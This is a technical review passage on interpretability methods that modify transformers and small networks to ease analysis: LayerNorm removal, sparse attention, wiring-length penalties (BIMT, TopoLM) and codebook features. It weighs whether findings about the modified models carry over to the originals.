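Layer normalisation makes interpretability harder because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on every component. If a residual stream is (3, −3), and one head contributed (2, −2) of that, the standard deviation is 3 and the normalised vector is (1, −1). Holding the divisor fixed, as researchers usually do, gives the head a share of (0.67, −0.67). But removing the head has no effect on the output, because it leaves (1, −1), which has a standard deviation of 1 and so still normalises to (1, −1).

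Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the varying standard deviation in LayerNorm with a fixed average. The remaining steps are linear and can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. Replacing it in every LayerNorm at once broke the model, and the loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined. Heimersheim therefore disabled the normalisations one at a time while fine-tuning GPT-2 small on roughly 500 million tokens of web text, which took about two hours on one GPU.

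The best model reached a loss of 3.000 on this kind of text. The original GPT-2 scored 3.095, but it lacked the new model's extra training on such text. A control with equal fine-tuning and its normalisation intact is a fairer comparison, and it reached 2.966. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, and says it is unknown whether findings from the new model would transfer to the original.

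*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and added a penalty to keep the standard deviation similar across tokens.

| GPT-2 size | Web text: fine-tuned control | Web text: no normalisation | Filtered Pile: original | Filtered Pile: no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
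| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

These gaps are small, and longer fine-tuning did not close them. Other procedures also remove normalisation with little increase in loss. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) phased it out in the same four models and reached mostly similar losses. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed it from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function, and the loss rose by only 0.009.

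The XL model without normalisation failed on a few unusual inputs. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning text, such as tabs and certain control characters. On the unfiltered version, the model's average loss was 130, against 2.44 for the original. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused this, with losses of up to 5 million on a single token. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Testing only on typical text would have missed the failure.

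Baroni and colleagues also compared the models' internals. In the original GPT-2 small, the usual estimate of an attention head's direct effect on the logits was off by 49% on average. Without normalisation, the error was zero. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, was no more accurate without normalisation, although researchers had often blamed its errors on normalisation. In GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without normalisation it stayed between 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink, fell from 55% to 45%.

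Removing normalisation disabled GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which are in the last MLP and affect all logits about equally. These neurons add a large vector to the residual stream, which raises its standard deviation, so normalisation shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less certain. Ablating the three strongest ones in GPT-2 medium increased the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without normalisation, which was also overconfident. The constraint serves here as an intervention and confirms that these neurons depend on normalisation. The fine-tuned control was important because fine-tuning alone had already weakened them.

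Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The evidence supports this well as a claim about what a GPT-2-class model needs once it has finished training, but the claim does not safely describe the original GPT-2, which uses normalisation to regulate its confidence and breaks if its divisors are fixed without retraining. Researchers can reasonably use the altered model to trace what each head writes to the output, provided they check the result in the original, but it is unsuitable for studying confidence or attention sinks.

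Researchers can answer some questions without retraining a model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ablating a head also changes the standard deviations that later normalisation layers divide by, so an apparent takeover might only be rescaling. To test this, the paper recorded every normalisation layer's statistics during an intact run of GPT-2 small and reused them during the ablations. Its method then identified the backup heads slightly better, scoring 0.98 instead of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), so rescaling had not produced the result.

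### Making attention sparse after training

Sparse-attention post-training makes a much larger change. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every attention edge in an already trained model. An edge is a link through which a head can move information from one token to another. Each gate is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open), with a probability of opening that depends on the query and key, and it multiplies the ordinary attention weight. A closed gate lets nothing through, whereas softmax alone always leaves some small positive weight.

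Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below a target. An automatic multiplier increases the pressure towards sparsity when the loss is below the target and eases it when the loss is above.

For GPT-2 small, the target was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original, and the final model used 0.22% of its attention edges. On the experiment's 64-token texts, that is fewer than ten edges per head. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the target was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original, and the final model used 0.44% of its attention edges. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

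Draye and colleagues found much smaller circuits in their sparse models. On a task that required copying a sequence of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only 9 in the sparse version. Those 9 heads also showed cleaner induction patterns. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer edges.

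Draye and colleagues report that their method reorganises the model's computation, so the nine heads are not simply the original's copying circuit with the clutter removed. When they ranked heads by importance on two other tasks, the top heads of the sparse and original models overlapped by 40–50%. Individual edges overlapped by 5–10%, against 2–5% for randomly paired heads. Attention to the first token stays high in the original's later layers, but in the sparse model it was almost zero from the sixth layer on. They also say that preserving the original circuit is not their goal.

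By Draye and colleagues' own account, then, this is an intervention, and it shows that GPT-2 can copy about equally well with far fewer heads. They also suggest that much of attention's computation is redundant, but this needs the same caution as the claim about normalisation, because the original model may still depend on edges that the retrained model can do without. They note that imposing a hard limit on the number of edges after training, without gradual adaptation, breaks a model.

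The amount of retraining probably matters too. Removing normalisation from GPT-2 small took Baroni and colleagues 1.5 GPU-hours, while making its attention sparse took a week on one GPU. Some heads might have changed roles during that week of further training even without the sparsity penalty. Training a copy of GPT-2 for the same extra time without the penalty would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of further training. Codebook fine-tuning, which forces hidden states into combinations of vectors from a fixed list, needs the same control.

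The sparse model may still reveal the original model's algorithm even where it is poor evidence about the original's units. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features for "large" lead to the answer "small". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. These heads attended to "large" because of features for both "large" and "opposite", which agrees with an earlier analysis of such prompts by Kamath and colleagues. A researcher could test whether the original GPT-2 does the same by altering its "opposite" features and checking whether attention to "large" falls. They could also alter the features in the sparse model and transfer the change to the original through a bridge, a learned map between the two models' activations.

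## Brain-inspired modular training: a penalty on wiring length

Draye and colleagues started from a trained GPT-2, whereas brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) applies its constraint from the first training step. If a BIMT network and a standard one share a mechanism, it therefore developed separately in each. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, start from the observation that long connections in a brain require energy, space and time. Ordinary training of an artificial network does not favor placing related neurons near each other, because one can swap any two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, without changing the loss or the usual penalties on weights.

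### The penalty and the swap

BIMT gives every neuron a position in a plane. The layers lie one above another, a distance *y\** apart, and the neurons of each layer sit at even intervals along a line. If *x* and *x*′ are the positions of two connected neurons along their lines, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the length of the connection is

*d* = *A*·|*x* − *x*′| + *y\**

and training minimises

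prediction loss + λ(Σ *d*·|*w*| + *y\**·Σ|*b*|)

where *w* runs over the weights and *b* over the biases. Setting *A* to zero gives an ordinary L1 penalty.

For modular addition, Liu and colleagues used *A* = 2 and *y\** = 0.5. A weight of 0.3 between two neurons directly above one another then has length 0.5 and adds 0.15λ to the loss. The same weight between opposite ends of the two layers has length 2.5 and adds 0.75λ. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero with a constant force proportional to the connection's length, so to survive, the long connection must lower the prediction loss five times as steeply as the short one must.

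Every 200 steps, the method also tries to swap neurons. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the top few, it finds the swap within the layer that shortens the wiring most, and the two neurons exchange positions but keep their weights. In the example, moving the far neuron directly above its input cuts the penalty from 0.75λ to 0.15λ. Gradient descent can easily miss this move because it would have to build a new connection while removing the old one.

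A swap doesn't change the network's function, so by itself it can only relocate a mechanism, but the penalty can also select a different solution. Suppose two outputs at opposite ends of a layer need the same signal, which is available at both ends of the layer below the hidden neurons. One solution uses a single hidden neuron at one end, with one incoming and two outgoing weights, each of size 1. The other uses a hidden neuron at each end, with four such weights in total. Under plain L1, the shared neuron has the lower penalty, 1.5λ compared with 2λ. With *A* = 2, its penalty rises to 3.5λ because one of its connections crosses the whole layer, while the penalty for the duplicated version stays at 2λ. A researcher who saw two separate modules in the trained network might conclude that the task has two separate parts, when the network had duplicated one computation because that lowered the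 penalty.

Liu and colleagues compared combinations of the method's components on one small problem, computing *x₁x₄* + *x₂x₃* and *x₁x₄* − *x₂x₃*. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules. Adding both the distance term and swaps gave two parallel modules. The test loss was slightly higher than with no penalty but lower than with L1 alone. When they then deleted small weights, the version without swaps held up as well as the full method. This is consistent with swaps mostly tidying the layout and the distance term changing the solution.

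### Results on small tasks

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts | Loss | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Formulas with shared parts | Loss | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Nested formula | Loss | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| In-context regression (transformer) | Loss | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
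| Permutation group S₄ | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |

The symbolic formulas are a good check on the method because their structure is known. One network had to compute *x₂*² + sin(π*x₄*) and (*x₁* + *x₃*)³, and it split into two modules that shared no inputs. Another had to compute *x₁*², *x₁*² + *x₂*² and *x₁*² + *x₂*² + *x₃*², and one of its layers had three active neurons, one for each square. For the nested formula √((*x₁* − *x₂*)² + (*x₃* − *x₄*)²), the only active neuron in the third hidden layer closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

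The way these networks compute each part is less likely to carry over to networks trained without the penalty. From the first network, Liu and colleagues extracted the approximation *x*² ≈ −1.33*x* + 1.84σ(1.53*x*), where σ is the network's activation function. It gives 0.98 at *x* = 1 and 0.83 at *x* = −1, but the correct value is 1 at both points. A network with no penalty on its weights is under less pressure to use such a rough approximation. The nested formula's loss was also about 11 times higher with BIMT, so these pairs of models are far from loss-matched.

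S₄ is the set of 24 ways to reorder four objects, and the task is to predict the result of doing one reordering after another. The BIMT network used only nine embedding neurons. Each reordering can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries, and Liu and colleagues say that this count agrees exactly with an earlier theory in which networks represent group elements as matrices. But their own follow-up test weakens this claim. The best linear map from the matrices to the learned embeddings left a relative squared error of 0.56, where zero would be a perfect fit. No linear map could fit perfectly, because one of the nine neurons gives the sign of a reordering (+1 for even, −1 for odd), which is the determinant of the matrix and not a linear combination of its entries. The learned embedding was also sparser than any of the three matrix versions they compared it with, so the penalty may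 have selected an unusually sparse code that happens to need nine neurons.

The transformer was small, with two layers, one head per layer and a residual stream of width 32. It received an example *x₁* with *y₁* = *w*·*x₁*, then a new *x*, and had to predict *w*·*x*. Liu and colleagues removed layer normalisation because it works against sparsity. They could swap neurons only within a head, or swap whole heads, and every layer that reads from or writes to the residual stream had to share one ordering. Earlier work had found *w* encoded linearly in transformers that do this kind of regression. In the BIMT model, no single neuron determined *w*, and pairs of neurons encoded it non-linearly. The penalty could explain this difference, but the earlier transformers also had a harder version of the task.

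### Addition modulo 59

Modular addition is the best of these tests because networks reach perfect accuracy with and without the penalty, and several groups have analysed how unpenalised networks solve it. The network gets two numbers from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Liu and colleagues gave each number a learned embedding of 32 values, fed both embeddings to an MLP with two hidden layers, and trained on 80% of the pairs.

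The finished network looked like a tree with three separate branches. The embedding neurons feeding two branches arranged the numbers in a circle, and those feeding the third arranged them in a three-dimensional bow tie. Removing one branch cut accuracy from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the branch, compared with 1.7% for chance.

Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting for error correction. They add that networks from other random starts usually had an odd number of modules. But if each module could usually compute the answer alone, removing one would leave two that usually gave the right answer, and accuracy would stay high. The steep drops in accuracy suggest that each module provides only partial evidence, which the network adds up.

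Research on networks without the wiring penalty explains why adding would be necessary. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. In their account, the embedding turns each number *a* into the sine and cosine of an angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus and *k* a whole number called the frequency. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs into the sine and cosine of the summed angle. Each candidate answer *c* then gets the score

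cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

added up over several frequencies. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer.

With one frequency and *p* = 59, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994, so a little noise can cause an error. Using frequencies 3 and 17 together widens the gap from 0.006 to 0.14, and adding frequency 44 widens it to 1.06. The gap grows because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. If BIMT's modules work like this, losing one should do about as much damage as Liu and colleagues saw.

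Nanda and colleagues' transformer relied on five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing all the others lowered it by 70%. Its neurons were also grouped by frequency. For 433 of the 512, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. The transformer therefore divided the work among cooperating groups of neurons without a wiring penalty.

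### The norm and the architecture also shape the solution

These comparison networks were also trained with penalties. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training. Without some such penalty, their networks memorised the training pairs and never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and weight decay favours whichever needs less weight.

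In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) showed how much can depend on the penalty. They asked which network has the largest margin for a given total size of weights. The margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, on the input where that gap is smallest. To measure size, they cubed the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights, added up the cubes and took the cube root. They proved that in a wide network with one hidden layer and squaring as its activation function, every neuron in the best solution has exactly one frequency, and every possible frequency appears. When they trained such a network with this measure of size as its penalty, it came very close to the prediction. A ReLU network with an ordinary squared penalty came less close, with about 90% of a typical neuron's weight pattern in one frequency.

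They also constructed a perfectly accurate network with no such structure, which stores each pair of inputs in two dedicated neurons. This takes 6,962 neurons when the modulus is 59. The network has a smaller margin, so training doesn't produce it. A network can therefore be perfectly accurate without circles, and whether it has them depends partly on what else training minimises.

BIMT penalizes a sum of absolute values, which Morwani and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. This penalty doesn't obviously encourage circles, because a cosine pattern over 59 numbers has about 6.9 times the absolute sum of a single non-zero weight with the same Euclidean length. Circles appeared anyway, which suggests that they come from the task and not from the wiring penalty. The evidence is weaker than it could be because the network had only 32 embedding neurons, too few to give each number its own.

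The architecture matters as well. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks modulo 59 without a wiring penalty and found two ways of using the circles. The "clock" algorithm is Nanda and colleagues': it multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two embedding vectors and works out the answer from the direction of the average, which needs only absolute values and so suits ReLU neurons. Its score has an extra factor:

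|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

When the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and the factor is tiny (0.03 for *k* = 1 and numbers 29 apart). The network has to use other circles for those pairs. In one pizza network, keeping a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%. Networks with strong attention tended towards the clock and those with weak attention towards the pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock.

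BIMT's MLP has no attention, so it more likely uses the pizza algorithm than the clock, but removing modules can't show which it uses because both algorithms need several circles. One could instead check whether the right answer's logit depends on *a* − *b*, which it does only in the pizza algorithm. Researchers also dispute how different the two algorithms are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations. They studied all the neurons of one frequency as a group, whereas the clock–pizza distinction concerns how the logits are calculated, so whether the two count as the same algorithm depends partly on how finely one describes an algorithm.

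### Which findings come from the penalty

| Finding in the BIMT network | Networks without the wiring penalty | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Circular embeddings | Common, including in Nanda and colleagues' transformer | The task, with help from ordinary weight penalties |
| Several modules that must work together | Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both found this | The task |
| Circles that line up with single embedding neurons | Researchers needed a Fourier transform or similar analysis to see the circles | The penalty, by relocation |
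| Branches that are separate in space | Neurons have no positions | The penalty and swaps |
| Three modules | Three to eight frequencies in small transformers | Unclear |
| A bow tie | Some networks have other three-dimensional curves | Unclear |

Three modules would not be surprising even without a wiring penalty, although the number looks like an effect of sparsity next to Morwani and colleagues' best solution modulo 59, which would use all 29 frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies, and BIMT's network has both. They also proved that the number needed to put the right answer comfortably ahead of every other grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula,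 four random frequencies modulo 59 have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4.

The bow tie is harder to interpret because published findings differ on how common circles are. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, passed a strict test of circularity. The rest included lines and three-dimensional curves. The bow tie could be another of these non-circular shapes, or the penalty could have distorted a circle to reduce the weights.

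Training the same MLP on the same pairs with no penalty, and again with plain L1, would help answer both questions. This would take many runs, because the details of BIMT networks are unstable. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights, the modules stayed mostly in place, but the wiring from the second hidden layer to the output was quite different.

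### Functional clusters and spatial clusters

A later experiment by Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), reported in *Growing Brains*, did include such controls. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. The tasks share subtasks, such as remembering a stimulus. Each network had 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and was trained with BIMT, plain L1 or no penalty. The researchers grouped neurons into functional clusters by how much their activity varied in each task. To test whether neurons in the same cluster were neighbours on the grid, they compared each network with 10,000 copies in which they had shuffled the positions of its important neurons.

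Only the BIMT network was more spatially organised than its shuffled copies. The other two looked randomly arranged, although earlier research had found functional clusters in recurrent networks trained on such tasks without any spatial constraint. The result was similar on a harder set of 84 tasks. It is therefore reasonable to look for functional clusters in a standard network, but not spatial ones, because its neurons have no meaningful order.

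The experiment doesn't show whether BIMT produced the same functional clusters as ordinary training and only moved the neurons in each cluster closer together. One could test this by rearranging the neurons of the finished L1 network with swaps alone. If its clusters became as compact as BIMT's, moving neurons would be enough to explain the difference.

### Automated circuit discovery on MNIST

If BIMT gathers related neurons together and removes the rest, automated tools should find circuits more easily. Nainani (2024) tested this with five MNIST networks in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. To find neurons that detect closed loops, Nainani patched activations from an image of an 8 into a run on an image of a 3, and kept the neurons that brought the logits closest to those for the 8. A second test used 4 and 9 to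 look for neurons that detect straight lines.

| Training | Logit difference, loops | Logit difference, lines | Search time, loops | Circuit sparsity, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 98.6% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 s | 98.2% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 s | 96.3% |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 95.5% |
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.4% |

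A lower logit difference is better, and Nainani concludes that BIMT improves circuit discovery. But L1 alone gives most of the improvement. For straight lines, BIMT's advantage over L1 alone is 0.05, within the margins of error of about 0.3, and the search was only about 2% faster than with no penalty. The raw logit difference may also make every penalised network look better than it is, because smaller weights can produce smaller logits and so smaller differences between them.

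The margins of error come from resampling images with only one trained network per method, so they don't cover variation between training runs. Nainani acknowledges that the test is restricted to MNIST and MLPs, and warns that making a network use fewer neurons could make those neurons polysemantic. The results are evidence that penalised networks are somewhat easier to search. But the test didn't check whether the circuit found in the BIMT network also exists in the unpenalised one, so it leaves open whether findings from penalised networks carry over to standard ones.

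### Spatial penalties in language models

Liu, Gan and Tegmark suggested fine-tuning large language models with BIMT but tested only small problems. The closest experiments with language models come from research on the brain. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a model of about the size of GPT-2 small and arranged the 784 output units of each attention and MLP block on a 28 × 28 grid. Their penalty acts on activity instead of weights. For pairs of units in small neighbourhoods, it compares how strongly their activations correlate with how close together they are:

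½ · (1 − corr(correlation of activations, 1/distance))

The penalty is zero when the units nearest each other also respond most alike. Rathi and colleagues treat the penalty as an easily computed substitute for wiring length, since units that respond alike tend to need the same connections. They also had to shuffle the grid positions separately for each layer, because otherwise the model lowered the penalty by passing one spatial pattern from layer to layer.

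They trained a control on the same 10 billion tokens without the penalty. The validation loss was 3.075 with the penalty and 2.966 without it. That gap of 0.11 is not trivial, since Heimersheim likened a gap of 0.05, on different text, to removing a fifth of GPT-2 small's parameters. With the penalty, accuracy on a grammar test fell from 0.76 to 0.71, while the score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

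Units that preferred nouns and units that preferred verbs formed separate patches in TopoLM. On a scale where 1 means that neighbours are perfectly alike and 0 means no spatial pattern, TopoLM's clustering score was 0.48 and the control's was 0.11. Rathi and colleagues also blurred the maps to imitate a brain scanner, which averages over many neurons. This raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the control's to 0.60, so most of the apparent organisation in a blurred map can come from the blurring.

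*Topoformer* (2025) reports spatial organisation in a model similar to BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, without a significant loss of performance. The model restricts connections to nearby units instead of adding a penalty. When Rathi and colleagues tested it, its noun–verb map was smooth, with a score of 0.66, but only about 11% of units had a significant preference for nouns or verbs. A smooth map is therefore weak evidence that a model has distinct groups of noun and verb units.

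None of these tests traces a circuit, and most of them cannot be compared directly with a standard transformer, because its units have no positions. The exception is the comparison between sentences and lists of unconnected words. Language areas in the human brain respond more to sentences. TopoLM's language-selective units did not show this difference, and the control also failed to match the human pattern, so Rathi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the underlying transformer and not to the penalty. To test the noun and verb patches, researchers could arrange the control's units on a grid after training, using only their correlations on ordinary text, and then present the nouns and verbs. Patches as clear as TopoLM's would mean that the standard model already had the same groups of units, scattered across each layer.

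## Codebook features: forcing hidden states to be discrete

A penalty on wiring length affects which neurons a network uses and where they sit, but each activation can still take any value. Codebook features restrict those values. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned trained transformers while forcing the outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks to be sums of a few vectors, called codes, from a finite learned list, called a codebook. Every feature in a standard network is active to some degree, and the researchers wanted the internal state to be more like that of ordinary software, where a variable is either set or not.

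### How a codebook replaces an activation

When a component outputs an activation vector *a*, the codebook compares it with every code *c* by cosine similarity:

*a*·*c* / (‖*a*‖‖*c*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The codebook replaces *a* with the sum of the *k* codes most similar to it.

Suppose *k* = 1 and there are three codes: *c₁* = (2, 0), *c₂* = (0, 2) and *c₃* = (−1, −1).

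| Activation | Cosine with *c₁*, *c₂*, *c₃* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.95, 0.32, −0.89 | (2, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.77, 0.64, −1.00 | (2, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.64, 0.77, −1.00 | (0, 2) |

The activations (3, 1) and (0.6, 0.5) give the same output, although one is four times as long as the other and their directions differ by 21 degrees. No later layer can recover those differences from the output. The activations (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) are only 0.14 apart, but their outputs are 2.83 apart. In the real models, layer normalisation removes most differences in length before the comparison, so the codebook mainly loses information about direction.

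Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the codebook's input and its output. The reconstruction loss adjusts only the codes and stops them from growing without limit, which could otherwise happen because cosine similarity ignores length. Choosing a code is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients for earlier layers as if the codebook had passed its input on unchanged. Only the chosen codes receive gradients.

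Each attention head has its own codebook, placed before the head's output matrix. An MLP codebook acts on the MLP's output before that output is added to the residual stream. The residual stream has no codebook, so in a model with codebooks only on attention, the MLPs still write unrestricted vectors to it.

The bottleneck is tighter when *k* is smaller. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits. In the largest model that Tamkin and colleagues trained, each head outputs 64 numbers, so the limit is about 1.4 bits per number, compared with 16 in a common uncompressed format. With *k* = 64 and the same number of codes, the limit rises to about 554 bits, or 8.7 per number.

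### A machine with 100 states

Tamkin and colleagues first tested the method on sequences with a known hidden structure. They generated the sequences with a finite-state machine that had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, each leading to ten others with equal probability. A four-layer transformer received the sequence one digit at a time. After a 4 and a 0, it had to identify state 40 and the states that could follow, then predict the first digit of one of them.

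In three of the four MLP layers, the researchers found codes that were active on the second digit of one state. Other codes were active on a particular digit when it followed a particular state. There are 686 such combinations, fewer than 1,000 because a state's successors often share a first digit. By the researchers' count, each MLP layer has 128 neurons, enough for one per state but not one per combination.

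"Codebook Features" compares each state code with the neuron that best identified the same state while catching the same share of its occurrences. When a code was active, its state was present 97.1% of the time on average, against 70.5% for the best neurons. But single neurons are a weak baseline, because a network can store a state as a direction across many neurons. A linear probe for each state would have been a stronger one. It would also have helped show whether the codes had separated the states or only labelled directions that were already separate.

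To test whether the codes affect predictions, the researchers replaced the current state's codes with another state's. Over 500 random transitions, replacing the codes in the MLP layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to the other state. Replacing them in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had much less effect, so the network mainly stores the state across several MLP layers.

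This is good evidence about the codebook model, but that model behaves quite differently from the original.

| Codebooks | *k* | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP (the model analysed) | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

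The share of valid transitions is more informative than next-digit accuracy, which can't approach 100% because the next state is random. The model with the clean state codes made an invalid transition more than a third of the time, about 11 times as often as the original. Findings from the model with *k* = 128 would be more likely to carry over, but in that model a state could correspond to a pattern of many codes.

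The codes also became less specific in later layers, where states that shared a code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit. This suggests that later codes represent the next output more than the current state.

### Language models and topic steering

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on children's stories (TinyStories) and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). The Wikipedia results show how much the constraint reduces performance.

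| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, *k* = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks in 16 groups, *k* = 64 in each | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, *k* = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, *k* = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |

They interpreted the model with attention codebooks and *k* = 8. Its loss is 0.33 higher than without codebooks, so it typically gives the correct token about 28% less probability. A standard model with 160 million parameters predicts about as well, so that is the loss-matched comparison, even though the codebook model's weights come from a larger one.

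Some codes had clear meanings, such as months after a preposition, names beginning with B, and years in the 2000s. Others were harder to interpret from the words they were active on. For example, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel", perhaps because attention can fetch information from nearby tokens. On simple text patterns, codes had over 30% higher precision than the best neurons on average, but the researchers had first picked out codes that seemed to follow such patterns. In the larger model, many codes had no comprehensible meaning. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) notes that the evidence for the codes' interpretability is mainly qualitative judgements. Gao and colleagues consider it an open question how the method behaves at larger scale.

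To steer a model's output, the researchers looked for topic codes, which are active on more than half the tokens of a passage, and switched them on at every token as the model wrote. Replacing one of the eight active codes in each relevant head with a football code raised the share of Wikipedia-style texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all eight with copies of that code raised it to 95%. In the story model, switching on one code in each relevant head raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%. The topic often appeared only after several words, where it fitted the sentence. The conference version, *Codebook Features* (2024), adds steering of pronoun gender.

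These results show that the codes influence what the codebook model writes, but the highest figures should be read with caution. A codebook always picks eight different codes, so the model never reaches a state with eight copies of one code on its own. The researchers also identified topics by keyword, so any text with the word "game" counted as being about video games.

### Did the original model have these codes?

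Findings about a codebook model are more likely to hold for a standard transformer if training starts from that transformer's weights, but fine-tuning can change a lot. The 410M model was fine-tuned on about 490 million tokens, roughly as many as Heimersheim used to remove normalisation from GPT-2 small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network. In an appendix, they repeat the training from random weights, and again with the original weights frozen so that only the codes are trained, which helps show how much the network had to change.

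| Attention codebooks | TinyStories (1 layer) | State machine (4 layers) | WikiText (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 59.27% | 96.77% | 50.52% |
| Codebooks, all weights fine-tuned | 57.91% | 96.39% | 46.16% |
| Codebooks, random starting weights | 55.67% | 52.35% | 38.53% |
| Codebooks, original weights frozen | 47.08% | 58.48% | 31.22% |
| Frozen, with codes trained only to reconstruct | 51.73% | 43.44% | 28.35% |

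The state-machine column gives valid transitions and the other two give next-token accuracy.

With the original weights frozen and only the codes trained, the WikiText model reached 31.22% accuracy, lower than a network that started from random weights. If the original heads had already produced sums of a few recurring vectors, the codes could have learned those vectors and accuracy would have barely changed. The original head outputs evidently did not fit this codebook, and fine-tuning had to adapt the network to it.

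The frozen runs probably exaggerate the mismatch, because with 24 layers of codebooks, later layers receive inputs that earlier codebooks have distorted. The one-layer story model did better, reaching 51.73% accuracy with codes trained only to reconstruct its activations, compared with 56.22% for the pretrained model without codebooks. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning may also be ordinary adaptation to the text, since fine-tuning the story model without codebooks raised its accuracy by 3 points. The researchers also did not tune the settings thoroughly for each run. Adding one codebook at a time to a frozen model would show which heads are already close to discrete.

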